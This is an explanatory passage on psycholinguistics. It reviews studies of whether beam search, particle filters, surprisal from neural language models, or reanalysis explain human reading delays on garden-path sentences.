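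A language model might underestimate the difficulty because it can take more interpretations into account than a person can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with grammar networks like those in the earlier studies. They trained 20 of them, using two parsing strategies, two collections of text and five random starts for each combination. They then ran word-synchronous beam search at twelve widths, keeping between 1 and 1,000 parses per word.

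At each beam width, they calculated a word's surprisal by averaging its probability over the parses in the beam, as in the formula above. They estimated how surprisal converts into reading time from the ordinary sentences that participants read between the garden-path sentences. If surprisal theory is right, the same conversion should work for both kinds of sentence.

Narrower beams made the garden paths harder for the networks, except when the beam kept only one parse. The surprisal added by the ambiguity was greatest when the beam kept between 2 and 10 parses, and it fell to a steady level as the beam widened. It was smallest with a single parse, because that parse was usually so poor that the critical word had high surprisal even in the unambiguous sentences.

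The increase was far too small to explain human reading times. The predicted delay remained a small fraction of the real one at every width, for all three kinds of sentence and both parsing strategies.

Timkey and colleagues then removed the right interpretation. They took the 1,000 parses from the widest beam, sorted them by interpretation, and calculated surprisal using only those with the wrong one. This corresponds to the second reader in the earlier example, for whom the ambiguity adds 11.0 bits instead of 5.6. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted delay is 22 milliseconds instead of 11, but people slow down by over 300. The networks showed the same pattern, with a larger effect that was still much too small.

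This result rules out beams that keep a fixed number of parses as well as beams that use Jurafsky's ratio. A pruning rule only determines which parses remain, so it can't make a word more surprising than it is when every remaining parse is wrong.

The networks predicted reading times for ordinary sentences better with wider beams, though widening them beyond about 25 parses helped little. Garden path effects, however, were largest with beams of 2 to 10 parses. If people could hold only a fixed number of parses, the same width should work best for both, so this difference is a further problem for the idea of a fixed limit.

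### Is reanalysis needed?

Timkey and colleagues conclude that a garden path probably requires an additional process, such as reanalysis. On this view, a reader keeps one or a few parses, and when a word fits none of them, the reader stops to reanalyze the sentence. Reanalysis takes time that the word's surprisal doesn't reflect.

Eye movements support this. Timkey and colleagues report that in their 2025 study, surprisal accounted for the garden path effect when readers carried on past the critical word, but greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread. A long average delay could therefore come from many readers who barely slow down and some who stop to reinterpret the sentence.

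Another possibility is that surprisal theory is right and the networks' probabilities are wrong. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trained GPT-2 further on garden path sentences so that its surprisal would match human reading times. On sentences left out of this training, the smallest version predicted 7% to 19% of the human delay at the word after the critical one before training, depending on the kind of sentence, and 73% to 83% afterward. It also became better at predicting reading times for ordinary text, but worse at predicting the text itself.

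This shows that some set of probabilities can explain most of the effect, but not that people's expectations match those probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues trained the model on the delays they wanted to explain, so if reanalysis causes the delays, the model may have learned to assign high surprisal wherever people reanalyse. The method can't fit everything, though. For another kind of difficult sentence, which psychologists usually explain by the limits of memory, the best model captured only 22% of the effect. The researchers still worry that if a model can be trained to produce almost any probabilities, no experiment could refute surprisal theory.

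A third approach measures how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure, regardless of how predictable the word is. After "The dog chased the", the word "table" is much more surprising than "cat", but both lead to the same parse. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, compared a parser's probabilities for every possible parse before and after each word. Their measure ranked the three kinds of garden path correctly by difficulty, unlike surprisal from a comparable network. It still underestimated the delays and was no better than other measures at predicting which sentences of the same kind were harder.

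The measure worked best when it gave the most weight to changes among the most probable parses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may keep only the more probable parses, as beam search does. They also note that a single process could still explain the long delays if reading time rises more than proportionally with the change in beliefs.

### Does a longer ambiguity make recovery harder?

Models that drop parses can also predict that a garden path gets worse the longer it lasts, because they have more time to lose the right parse. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) derive this prediction in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* for the particle filter, a relative of beam search that keeps a random sample of parses instead of the best ones. After each word, it draws a new sample from the old one.

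Suppose a reader samples five parses and the right interpretation has a probability of 0.2. The first sample misses that interpretation 33% of the time. If the reader then draws five parses from that sample at the next word, the chance of having lost it rises to 48%, even if the word gave no information. Maina-Kilaas and Levy proved that repeated draws raise the average surprisal of the word that resolves the ambiguity. Their approximations and simulations show a faster rise when that word supports the less probable interpretation. The effect shrinks as the sample grows, and it disappears if the reader keeps every parse.

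*Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) tested whether garden-path sentences delay readers more when the ambiguous phrase is longer. One sentence was "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", and a longer version replaced "the policy" with "the policy for hiring". One experiment used self-paced reading, and in the other people chose each word from a pair. Across the 392 participants, the garden paths caused clear delays, but the extra words did not significantly increase them.

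When the sentence continued after "changed", the longer version even tended to cause slightly less difficulty. It tended to cause more difficulty when "changed" was the last word, but people may slow down at the end of a sentence for other reasons.

The result is stronger evidence against a small particle filter than against Jurafsky's model. Maina-Kilaas and Levy expect beam search to show the effect at least as strongly, but their proofs cover only random sampling. A rule based on the ratio between two interpretations drops the weaker one immediately or not at all if the extra words don't change that ratio.

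### Interpreting words and choosing them

The beam in these models holds different parses of the same words. Since a reader doesn't choose the words, this is closer to Harpy's speech recognition than to a language model choosing between texts.

This makes beam search more natural for understanding than for writing. Each word a reader or listener receives is new evidence, which can rule out a leading parse or support one that was behind. A model choosing its own words gets no such evidence, because every token it adds comes from the same probabilities. In understanding, all the parses also advance together with each incoming word, so the objection that people don't develop their ideas in step has less force here.

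A reader also doesn't have to settle on one parse at every word and can form expectations from several at once, as surprisal theory assumes, but a speaker has to choose one word to say next. Someone could therefore keep several parses of a sentence they hear and still compose only one sentence at a time when they reply.
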